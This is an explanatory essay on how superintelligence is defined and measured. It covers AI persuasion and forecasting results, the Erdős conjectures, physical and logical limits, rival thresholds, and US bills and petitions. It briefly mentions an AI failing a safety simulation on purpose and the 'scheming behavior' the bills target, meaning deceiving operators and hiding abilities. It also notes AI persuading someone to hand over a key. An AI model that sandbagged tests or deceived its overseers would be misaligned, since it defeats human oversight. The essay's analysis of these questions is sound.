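*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes, and people weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something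 non-political.

| Persuader | Extra shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in their old conversations. This coaching seemed to help a little, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

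Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

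In Bostrom's terms, this is closer to speed superintelligence than quality superintelligence. At a human pace, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-prepared debater. It might have done better with a strategy designed for short messages, since it was still trying to win by supplying information. Even so, the result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, because speed made the AI clearly better than debaters it had otherwise only matched, and persuasion isn't a game.

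It doesn't show whether their prediction is right, since people can agree with a policy without giving anything up. The fourth experiment was a slightly better test. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

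Narayanan and Kapoor had already replied to this kind of evidence in their 2025 essay. They were discussing an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus. They pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily, so such a test provides little evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. The same objection applies to a £1 bonus. A better test might try to persuade people to swap a £5 bonus for a £4 one when nobody else would benefit.

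Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. This shows that trained people weren't near the ceiling for changing opinions in a typed conversation. The AI may not have been near it either, since it failed to win over about half of the people who had been opposed.

Most of the effect also faded. When researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. All of these conversations were in writing and between strangers, and a friend or family doctor may have advantages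 that a stranger who writes quickly lacks.

### Forecasting

Forecasting has a ceiling because nobody can know some things in advance. A common way to score a forecast is to take the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event really has probability p, given everything anyone could find out, a forecaster who says q will score on average

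p(1 − p) + (q − p)<sup>2</sup>

Only the second part depends on skill. For an event with a 70% chance, the best possible forecaster scores 0.21 on average, someone who says 60% scores 0.22, and someone who says 50% scores 0.25. Even after 300 such questions, the best forecaster's lead over the one who says 60% would be only about twice the typical variation from chance. Real differences in skill are therefore hard to detect near the ceiling.

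Since 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores for each season, where a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
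| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals had a statistically significant lead in three of the first four seasons but not in either season of 2026. Metaculus reports scoring 297 questions in the spring, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side.

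Individual professionals still had an edge in the summer, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the best ten, so a larger group did worse when most of its extra members were weaker.

A more widely reported contest, the Metaculus Cup, is open to the public. In September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It adds that the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best, and that the cup covers only four months, so it doesn't test forecasts years ahead.

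The best human forecasters are often called superforecasters. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared them with AI on the institute's own questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed in *Not So Fast*. It said language models hadn't matched its forecasters in client work, though it conceded that the sample was small. It also cited Metaculus's statement that professionals had led "by a large margin" in every competition, but that is no longer true of the 2026 results.

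In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. For now, that is too strong a claim about forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't forecast meaningfully better than trained people, and the best systems have only roughly matched them.

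We would expect a tie if people and machines were both close to the ceiling, but also if AI were improving steadily and happened to be passing the human level in 2026. The bots' lead should stay near zero in the first case and grow in the second. The change between spring and summer was too small to tell the two cases apart.

There may be more room to exceed human performance in long-range forecasts. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and co-authors found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Ordinary forecasters were evidently far from the best possible accuracy, and superforecasters may not have reached it either. The best possible accuracy also depends on the available information. An event that looks 70% likely from news reports may look 95% likely to someone who has read a thousand local planning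 documents, and an AI can read far more of them than a team of people can.

### Sixty-eight problems that nobody had solved

In research mathematics, an AI can attempt problems that people have tried and failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all of them still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. He included only problems whose solution, if a human had found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

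Three of the 68 conjectures concern the number of colours needed to colour a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is five, six or seven, and the set contains one for each answer.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs on 68 mathematical conjectures. Each AI had one try at each conjecture and had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. It could spend up to $300 and 72 hours, with no internet access but with an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or 2 of the 68.

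Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 problems had been solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone on any budget. Many came from OpenAI's October release, which used its stronger unreleased model. The difference between 2 and 17 therefore doesn't show how much a larger budget would have helped Astra.

Bloom included only unsolved problems, so the human score was 0% on the day the set was made. Astra's score of 3% means it solved two of the 68 problems. This doesn't show that Astra is better than mathematicians at such problems, since some mathematicians might have solved a few of them if they had put aside their other work. To compare the two fairly, someone would have to pay good mathematicians to attempt the same problems for a fixed time.

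Nobody knows the highest possible score on this test either. It may be below 100%, because the usual axioms of mathematics might not be enough to prove or disprove some of the conjectures.

### Limits that apply to any mind

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on superintelligence: physics, real time, physical manipulation, ignorance, computational complexity and logic. They warn that it is hard to judge from this list whether feats such as "curing" ageing or simulating a whole human brain are possible.

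Physics limits how much computing a given supply of energy can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at that minimum is enough to erase 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. Suppose a human-level AI needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, as Karnofsky assumed, and each operation erases a thousand bits. The power used by one brain could then run 70,000 such AIs. This limit is so high that it is little help in predicting the next few decades.

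The speed of light becomes a constraint sooner. A signal needs at least 0.13 seconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the far side and back. To a mind thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person, like Bostrom's emulation, that would seem like 22 minutes. If such a mind were spread around the world, its parts would think a great deal between messages, much as separate people do. Inside one building, the delay would seem like less than a hundredth of a second. The speed of light therefore doesn't rule out a very fast mind, but one the size of a planet would be hard to distinguish from a group of minds.

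Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately enough, such as clinical trials, have to run in real time, but a better mind can learn as much from fewer of them. Suppose a disease has 1,024 possible causes, all equally likely, and each experiment takes a month. Testing one cause at a time would take about 43 years on average. Experiments that each eliminate half of the remaining causes would find the answer in ten months. If each experiment gives only a yes or a no, no mind, however intelligent, can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten experiments. The million expert instances could save more time by running experiments in parallel, but each experiment would still take a month.

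Physical work has similar limits. Building a factory takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter can't be made at all with a finite supply of energy. This rules out building anything instantly, but we can't infer from this how much faster a superintelligence could build a factory than today's engineers can.

Incomplete knowledge limits prediction, especially in chaotic systems, where small errors grow quickly. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a useful forecast by only about ten days. Real weather forecasts become random after about 15 days, according to the Hindustan Times. Even AIXI, the theoretical upper bound on intelligence, has to act on incomplete observations. But a system that can't predict every detail may still predict averages, just as we can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January. It may also control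 what it can't predict. A cyclist stays upright by correcting each wobble without knowing which way the next one will go.

Complexity theory studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. The work needed to guarantee perfect play at chess or Go grows exponentially as the board gets larger. Programs can still beat every human on ordinary boards because they only need to play well, not perfectly. Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that complexity limits often describe the worst case, while approximate solutions do well in practice.

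The limit does hold for breaking a code by trying every key. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. If trying each one erased a single bit at room temperature, a conventional computer would need nearly three trillion times the energy that the Sun will give off in its lifetime. A superintelligence couldn't do that, but it could look for a mistake in the software or persuade someone to hand over the key.

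The most certain limits come from logic. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms suitable for ordinary arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A superintelligence therefore couldn't settle every mathematical question or find every bug, though it could still prove a particular theorem or show that a particular program is free of errors.

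These results don't give people an advantage over machines unless human thought involves something no computer can do. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that it might, but few researchers agree. If he is wrong, people and AI systems face the same difficulty with the remaining Erdős conjectures. After years of failing to prove one, they might still be unable to tell whether a proof is impossible or just too hard for them to find.

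## Where different definitions put the threshold

Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually every domain. Two people can accept this definition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. To settle the matter, they need to specify the *comparator* (the human or group that the system must outperform), how much better the system must be, on what share of tasks, and how much time and which tools each side gets. If a definition leaves any of these open, whoever applies it has to choose.

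Researchers and forecasters set very different thresholds for superintelligence. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems into levels of performance and calls a general system at the top level artificial superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how fast AI will improve, uses a more demanding definition. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) places superintelligence at level AAI-5 of a scale for autonomous AI (AAI). That scale is inspired by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use.

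Two more definitions come from people who collect predictions. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts called this "high-level machine intelligence", but it is close to what others call superintelligence. A Metaculus question about how long superintelligence will take to follow AGI needs a rule for deciding when superintelligence has arrived.

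| Definition | Comparator | Margin | Share of tasks | Time and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Every human | Any | Very high, but probably below 100% | Left open |
| AI Futures Project | The best humans | Twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional | 95% of remote jobs in the US | Present day; the AI gets a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
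| AI Impacts survey | Human workers | Better and cheaper | Every task | Machines work unaided |
| Metaculus question | The best humans in each field | None, since equalling them is enough | Every task people could do in 2021 | The AI gets seven days to learn a task |
| Chojecki, AAI-5 | Teams of experts, or the best existing AI | Statistically significant | At least 95% of task families | The same limits for both sides |
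| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Reliably better, in a tenth of the time | Virtually all | The experts get ten years and 2010 technology |

### One label, different comparators

The labels "AGI" and "superintelligence" are little help in comparing these thresholds because sources define them differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AGI with one well-educated adult. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, full AGI has intelligence like that of large groups of top experts combined, and superintelligence begins beyond that. A machine that barely met this threshold for full AGI would be close to what Genewein and colleagues call superintelligence.

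The longer essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), describes superintelligence, at minimum, as many AGIs working together at 100 times human speed, each much more capable than the top human expert. The million expert instances fall short of this in both ability and speed.

The label can shift between papers by the same author. Chojecki first reserved the term "superintelligence" for AAI-5, but *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper on the same scale, describes AAI-4, or "AGI", as a behavioural analogue of superintelligent performance.

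*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that AGI and superintelligence have the same threshold. On this view, humans have only some of the abilities of a truly general intelligence. An AGI could run faster than a person, work as a group and do things people can't, so it would already have all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. The argument works if "general" means able to do everything, but most writers use "AGI" for a system about as general as a person, which leaves a gap between AGI and superintelligence.

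Genewein and colleagues address whether a system must beat each human or all of them together. They compare the system with the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve if it recruited from the whole human population. The group may give the job to its best member or to a team of whatever size works best. This choice matters because a team can do worse than one person, as the AI agents did in the planning game.

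Under Chojecki's definition, a system can be compared with the best existing AI instead of a team of experts. The threshold then rises whenever someone releases a better model. If two companies built equally capable superintelligences and each had to beat the other's, neither would reach AAI-5.

### Ahead by how much

In Morris and colleagues' scheme, a superhuman system has to outperform 100% of humans, by any margin. The three levels below that start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill. If a million people can do a job, 10,000 of them are above the 99th percentile, so a system can improve a great deal between that level and superhuman. The scheme has no higher level to mark progress after a system outperforms everyone.

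It can even be unclear whether a system outperforms every human. Morris and colleagues count the chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero as superhuman at a narrow task. The Go program KataGo seems to qualify too, since it beats professionals in normal play, but amateurs can beat it with a trick that uses a ring of stones. Whether it outperforms 100% of humans depends on whether we judge it by its usual games or its worst ones.

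The AI Futures Project requires a much larger lead. A superintelligence has to be ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. Chess ratings give a rough idea of the size of this lead, although the Project doesn't use them. If the median professional is rated 2400 and the best human 2882, they are 482 points apart, so a superintelligence would have to be 964 points above the best human, at 3846.

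Even if engine ratings were comparable with human ones, the strongest engines, at around 3600, would fall short of superintelligence at chess. They might never reach it, because draws limit how far ahead even a perfect player can get. A definition can therefore require a larger margin than a task allows, so that no possible system could meet it.

The Project measures the gap in standard deviations so that the same measure works for any profession. It also replaces the actual median professional with the median we would get if everyone who took the SAT, an American college entrance test, had trained for the job. Otherwise, a small profession that admits only very able people would have a different threshold from a large one.

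If a million people trained, the best would be about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligence would have to be three times as far above the median, or about 14.3 standard deviations, which corresponds to an IQ of 314. We would expect one such person in 5 × 10<sup>45</sup>. Because no such population exists, the Project suggests imagining samples from parallel Earths.

This avoids the problem that ranks stop at the best living human, but it assumes that more Earths would keep producing better people. There may be a level that no human brain can reach, however many people we sample. Any AI above that level would be ahead of 100% of them, so the formula would put it infinitely far above the median. It would pass the threshold, but we couldn't say by how much.

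Chojecki requires the AI's average lead over the experts to be large compared with the uncertainty in the measurement, for example twice the standard error. Suppose an AI scores one percentage point higher than the experts on average, and the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of ten points. On 100 tasks, the lead equals one standard error, and the AI fails. On 400 tasks, the same lead equals two standard errors, and the AI passes. Passing is therefore evidence that the AI is better than the experts, but not that it is much better.

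At other tasks, a system cannot outperform people at all. A careful child can always draw at noughts and crosses, so a system that had to beat people at everything could never qualify. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) avoids this problem by requiring a superhuman AGI to outperform a human player in at least one game and never do worse in any. Human experts must also judge that its play is never below average. But this rule is too easy to satisfy, because a machine that beat people at one game and only matched them at every other would count as superhuman.

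### What 95% is a percentage of

Morris and colleagues don't say what share of tasks a general system must master. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, since people count as generally intelligent despite gaps in their abilities. Testers would also keep adding to the list of tasks.

They add that to show a system hasn't reached a level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold below 100%, unless the allowed failures are on unusual tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their levels, argues that without firmer evidence behind such measures, researchers struggle to communicate how far AI has come and governments struggle to regulate it well.

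A percentage also depends on what we count. The AI Futures Project counts jobs, and a job usually consists of many tasks. Suppose an AI can do 95% of tasks, and the ones it can't do are scattered at random. If each job involves 20 different tasks, the AI may be able to take over only about 36% of jobs (0.95<sup>20</sup>). But if all the tasks it can't do belong to a few unusual jobs, it can take over nearly all jobs.

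Chojecki counts families of tasks, such as a group of software tasks, and uses the average result within each. An AI could fail completely at some tasks in a family and still pass if it did well enough on the rest. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki instead scores a system by its worst result among the sets of tests in a family, so one serious weakness makes it fail.

The requirement for AAI-5 is inconsistent. It sets the share of families at 95% but also requires a significant lead in every family, which makes the share 100%. Chojecki points this out and keeps the 95% "as a reminder".

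The choice of unit matters because AI abilities are so uneven. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that a Google DeepMind model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Newer models may read clocks better. Reading a clock would hardly count in a list of thousands of tasks, but a nurse or a pilot may need to read a dial many times a day.

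Small changes in wording can also have a large effect on forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project, the median answer in the 2023 survey was that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047 but would not be able to take over every occupation until 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first. The researchers may have pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation". The 69-year gap between their answers is a reason to be careful when comparing forecasts based on different definitions.

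### Ten years of work with 2010 technology

People do better with better tools, so a threshold based on human performance can move. An ordinary chess player with a laptop can now beat any world champion. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. If that counted as human performance, nothing could exceed it.

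One definition compares a superintelligence with groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly as many as work in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. Each group spends ten years on a single problem and is limited to the technology and knowledge of 2010. A superintelligence has to outperform such groups reliably, in about a tenth of the time or less.

Genewein and colleagues say these resources would not be enough to build a superintelligence first. There is some historical evidence for this, since actual researchers starting with the technology of 2010 had produced GPT-3 by 2020, a language model well short of superintelligence. The date could be earlier, but it has to stay fixed so that the threshold doesn't rise as people get better tools.

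The definition limits the human experts to 2010 tools but doesn't limit the superintelligence's tools. Biologists began using CRISPR to edit genes after 2010, so the experts would have to invent the method before using it, while a superintelligence built in 2035 could look it up. Some of its lead over the experts would therefore come from discoveries other people made in those 25 years.

Nobody can run this comparison, either. The closest substitute is what a real research field achieved in a decade, but its members work on thousands of different problems and often compete with each other. The same people could probably achieve more by working together on one problem.

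The other definitions handle tools differently. Metaculus uses the tasks people could do in 2021, and the AI Futures Project imagines placing the AI in the present, which at publication was the end of 2025. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people may use tools, including AI. They suggest judging the safety of a self-driving car against a driver who has modern AI safety features, because that driver is the real alternative. This comparison is sensible for deciding which car to allow on the road, but less useful for finding out whether the car drives better than people, since the driver's result partly depends on another machine.

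Genewein and colleagues also consider a test that needs no date, which they call "human obsolescence". A system passes if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This can be a higher threshold than beating people. In chess, for some years after computers overtook the world champion, a strong player and a program together could still beat a program alone, so the programs did not yet pass this test.

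They think this threshold could be much higher than their main one, because people working with AI may still contribute long after AI outperforms people working without it. They also dislike the implication that people would have no role left, since someone would still have to use a superintelligence to produce things that people find worthwhile, even if nobody could improve its work. For these reasons they keep the comparison with the experts of 2010.

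### Three invented systems

We can apply the six definitions to three systems. The first is a single copy of a mind that runs at human speed and is far better than any human at everything. The second is the million expert instances. The third is superb at 95% of tasks and poor at the rest. We assume that all three can control robots, so that physical work doesn't decide the results.

| Definition | One mind far above any human | A million expert instances | Superb at 95% of tasks, poor at the rest |
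|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Yes | Only as a group, and perhaps not on enough tasks | Probably, if the failures are on unusual tasks |
| AI Futures Project | Only if many copies can run | No | Only if its failures fall in a few jobs |
| AI Impacts survey | If it is cheap enough | Depends on which workers it must beat | No |
| Metaculus question | Yes | No | Only if it can learn the rest in a week |
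| Chojecki, AAI-5 | Not if teamwork adds nothing | Possibly, if the instances are cheap | No, if it trails the experts in any family |
| Genewein and colleagues | Only if it gets through work extremely fast | On work that they can divide | Probably not |

The single mind may fail to meet AAI-5. Chojecki measures coordination by comparing a system that works alone with the same system divided into several roles, under the same total budget. AAI-5 requires a coordination score of at least 0.9, but a mind that already does everything as well as possible by itself would score zero because dividing it would bring no improvement. AAI-5 also requires the system to keep improving itself, so a superb system that never changed would fail too. These requirements may be good signs of an advanced AI, but they don't measure how far it exceeds people.

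A single mind faces a different problem in meeting Genewein and colleagues' definition. In ten years, 30,000 experts who each work 2,000 hours a year put in 600 million hours. A mind that works without a break for one year has 8,760 hours, so to match them on work they can divide perfectly, it has to achieve almost 70,000 times as much per hour as one expert. On a problem that depends on one deep insight, it may need no such advantage, because more experts might not help.

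The million instances, by contrast, put in 8.76 billion hours in a year, about 15 times as many as the experts do in ten. They should easily outperform the experts on work they can divide. But each instance has only 8,760 hours for sequential work, while each expert has 20,000. If every step has to wait for the previous one, the instances need to think at least 2.3 times as fast as people to finish in a year.

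Under the AI Futures Project's definition, adding more instances wouldn't do much to make a system count as superintelligent, because each instance is only a good expert. The Project's lower level, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", requires systems to be at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and these instances fall slightly short of even that. Genewein and colleagues say that a broad expert-level system is arguably already a form of superintelligence, though it falls below their main definition.

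The third system is the hardest to classify. A person might reasonably call it superintelligent after watching it design a drug, but refuse to after watching it fail at something simple. The AI Futures Project's definition excludes it if its weaknesses are scattered over many jobs, but may include it if they are all in jobs that few people do, even though it can do the same share of tasks in both cases.

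### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra most resembles the third system. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that it scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that set of math problems. It did much worse on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules players must work out as they play. People can solve every game. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard *harness*, the software through which a model sees a test and acts on it.

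Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context as it works. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models fairly. The AI Futures Project's definition would probably allow the harness with OpenAI's features, since it gives the AI a large company's resources and three months to prepare. The same model can therefore look clearly worse than people or about as good as them, depending on which tools are allowed.

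Even with the higher score, Astra doesn't meet any of the six definitions on the evidence available. Excellence at mathematics isn't enough for Genewein and colleagues, who exclude systems that are superhuman in only one field. Nobody has shown that Astra outperforms the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as Morris and colleagues require, or that it could do 95% of remote jobs at the level the AI Futures Project sets. It also fits the survey and Metaculus definitions poorly, because they include every task.

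If a later model removed these weaknesses, it might reach Morris and colleagues' top level well before it reached Genewein and colleagues' threshold. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 an AI translated a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Few programmers could do that alone, but 30,000 experts dividing the work would each have only about 17 lines to translate.

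## How laws, petitions and companies define superintelligence

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports both events and says Trump seemed unaware of the word's specific meaning in AI. He used it for AI in general, while the bill concerns machines that surpass people.

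### A new official name for AI

A week later, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). For now, the new term takes its definition from an existing federal statute's definition of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives that definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

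A spam filter and a program that recommends films both fit this description. A system doesn't have to be better than people at anything to count, so the order's definition doesn't depend on any of the three readings.

The order also started work on a new definition. Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* reports that the White House wants it to reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier". This comes closest to the open-ended reading. But if only systems at the frontier counted, a system could be Super Intelligence one year and stop qualifying the next because a competitor released a better one.

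The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to send him a proposed definition for Congress to consider. No proposal appears to have become public by early December. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be published, so the adviser may still have met the deadline.

Anyone can check whether an agency complies with the order by searching its new documents for the old words. Arnold & Porter say that the order changes no statute and imposes no duties on private companies. A new definition could matter more if Congress adopted it in place of the old one. Suppose a law requires agencies to check their AI systems for bias. If "Super Intelligence" replaced "AI" in that law and covered only the most advanced systems, an agency could stop checking a simple program that sorts job applications.

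A government official who uses "superintelligence" to warn about machines far more capable than people can no longer expect colleagues to know that the warning doesn't include spam filters.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The sponsors changed their definition before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September, counted a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. Chatbots already match most people at translation, school mathematics and summarising documents, so this wording might have banned products that millions of people use.

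The sponsors' 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher threshold. It describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

The first half of this definition doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform. If the comparison is with a typical adult, and "domains" are subjects such as law, chemistry and medicine, some existing models may already qualify. If it is with the best expert in each domain, nobody has shown that any model qualifies. The release also sets no minimum margin, so a system slightly better than people would be banned along with one far beyond them.

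The second half of the bill's definition concerns danger, and a system needs to meet only one half. A program that could design a catastrophic virus might be banned even if it couldn't hold a conversation. The million expert instances might be banned too if, as Karnofsky argues, a large enough population of human-level minds could overpower humanity. The bill can therefore cover many cooperating minds if a court treats the instances as one AI. If a thousand companies each ran a thousand instances, it would be hard to say who had deployed a superintelligence.

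Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. A regulator could run a simulation, but a system that failed to disempower people there might still succeed in the real world, or might have failed on purpose.

The bill partly avoids this problem by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Testers can look for each one separately. But the last two are so broad that, read literally, they cover poker programs that bluff and coding assistants that edit their own settings files.

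Such details matter because people who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the definition would have to survive constitutional scrutiny. A developer may also not know what a model can do until after training it.

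The bill's approval process would help with this. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its approval before public deployment. A developer could then ask the department for a decision instead of guessing how a court would rule, but the department would still need a way to decide.

According to Landes, the bills are S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, and both are in committee. They will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the sponsors could reintroduce the bill with better prospects, but Trump could still veto it.

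### When matching people is enough

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and may be able to change its own functions in ways that escape human control.

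This threshold is much lower than most researchers' because a system only has to match people. S. 2604, another bill before the U.S. Congress, defines artificial *general* intelligence as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". That is almost the same level of ability, so a system could be AGI under one bill and superintelligence under the other.

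The Hawley and Blumenthal definition fits the single-mind reading best, but it doesn't require the mind to be far above ours. It also excludes some systems that nearly everyone would call superintelligent. For example, a machine that could answer any question better than all of humanity could, but only when asked, and that couldn't alter itself, wouldn't count because it would lack two of the three features.

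This matters less than it would in the Sanders and Casar bill, because the Act is meant to gather evidence and doesn't ban superintelligence. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains that the Department of Energy would have to start a testing programme within 90 days and send Congress a plan for permanent rules within 360. Testers would look for problems such as "scheming behavior", which includes deceiving operators and hiding abilities, and they could do this without deciding whether a system was superintelligent.

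### A petition and a draft treaty

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted this demand in a draft bill on data centres and named the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the statement's supporters.

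The Statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This leaves open whether the system must outperform each human or all of them together. The physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's leader, has said that a cluster of AIs smarter than all of humanity would count. On his interpretation, the Statement covers many cooperating minds as well as a single one, and the million expert instances would be banned if they worked together well enough.

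A petition can leave such questions open because nobody has to obey it. The vagueness may even help, since people who imagine different things can sign the same text. A government that tried to carry out the demand would have to answer those questions. Timing would also be a problem, because the Statement asks for a ban on *development*, and a system's abilities can be tested only once it exists.

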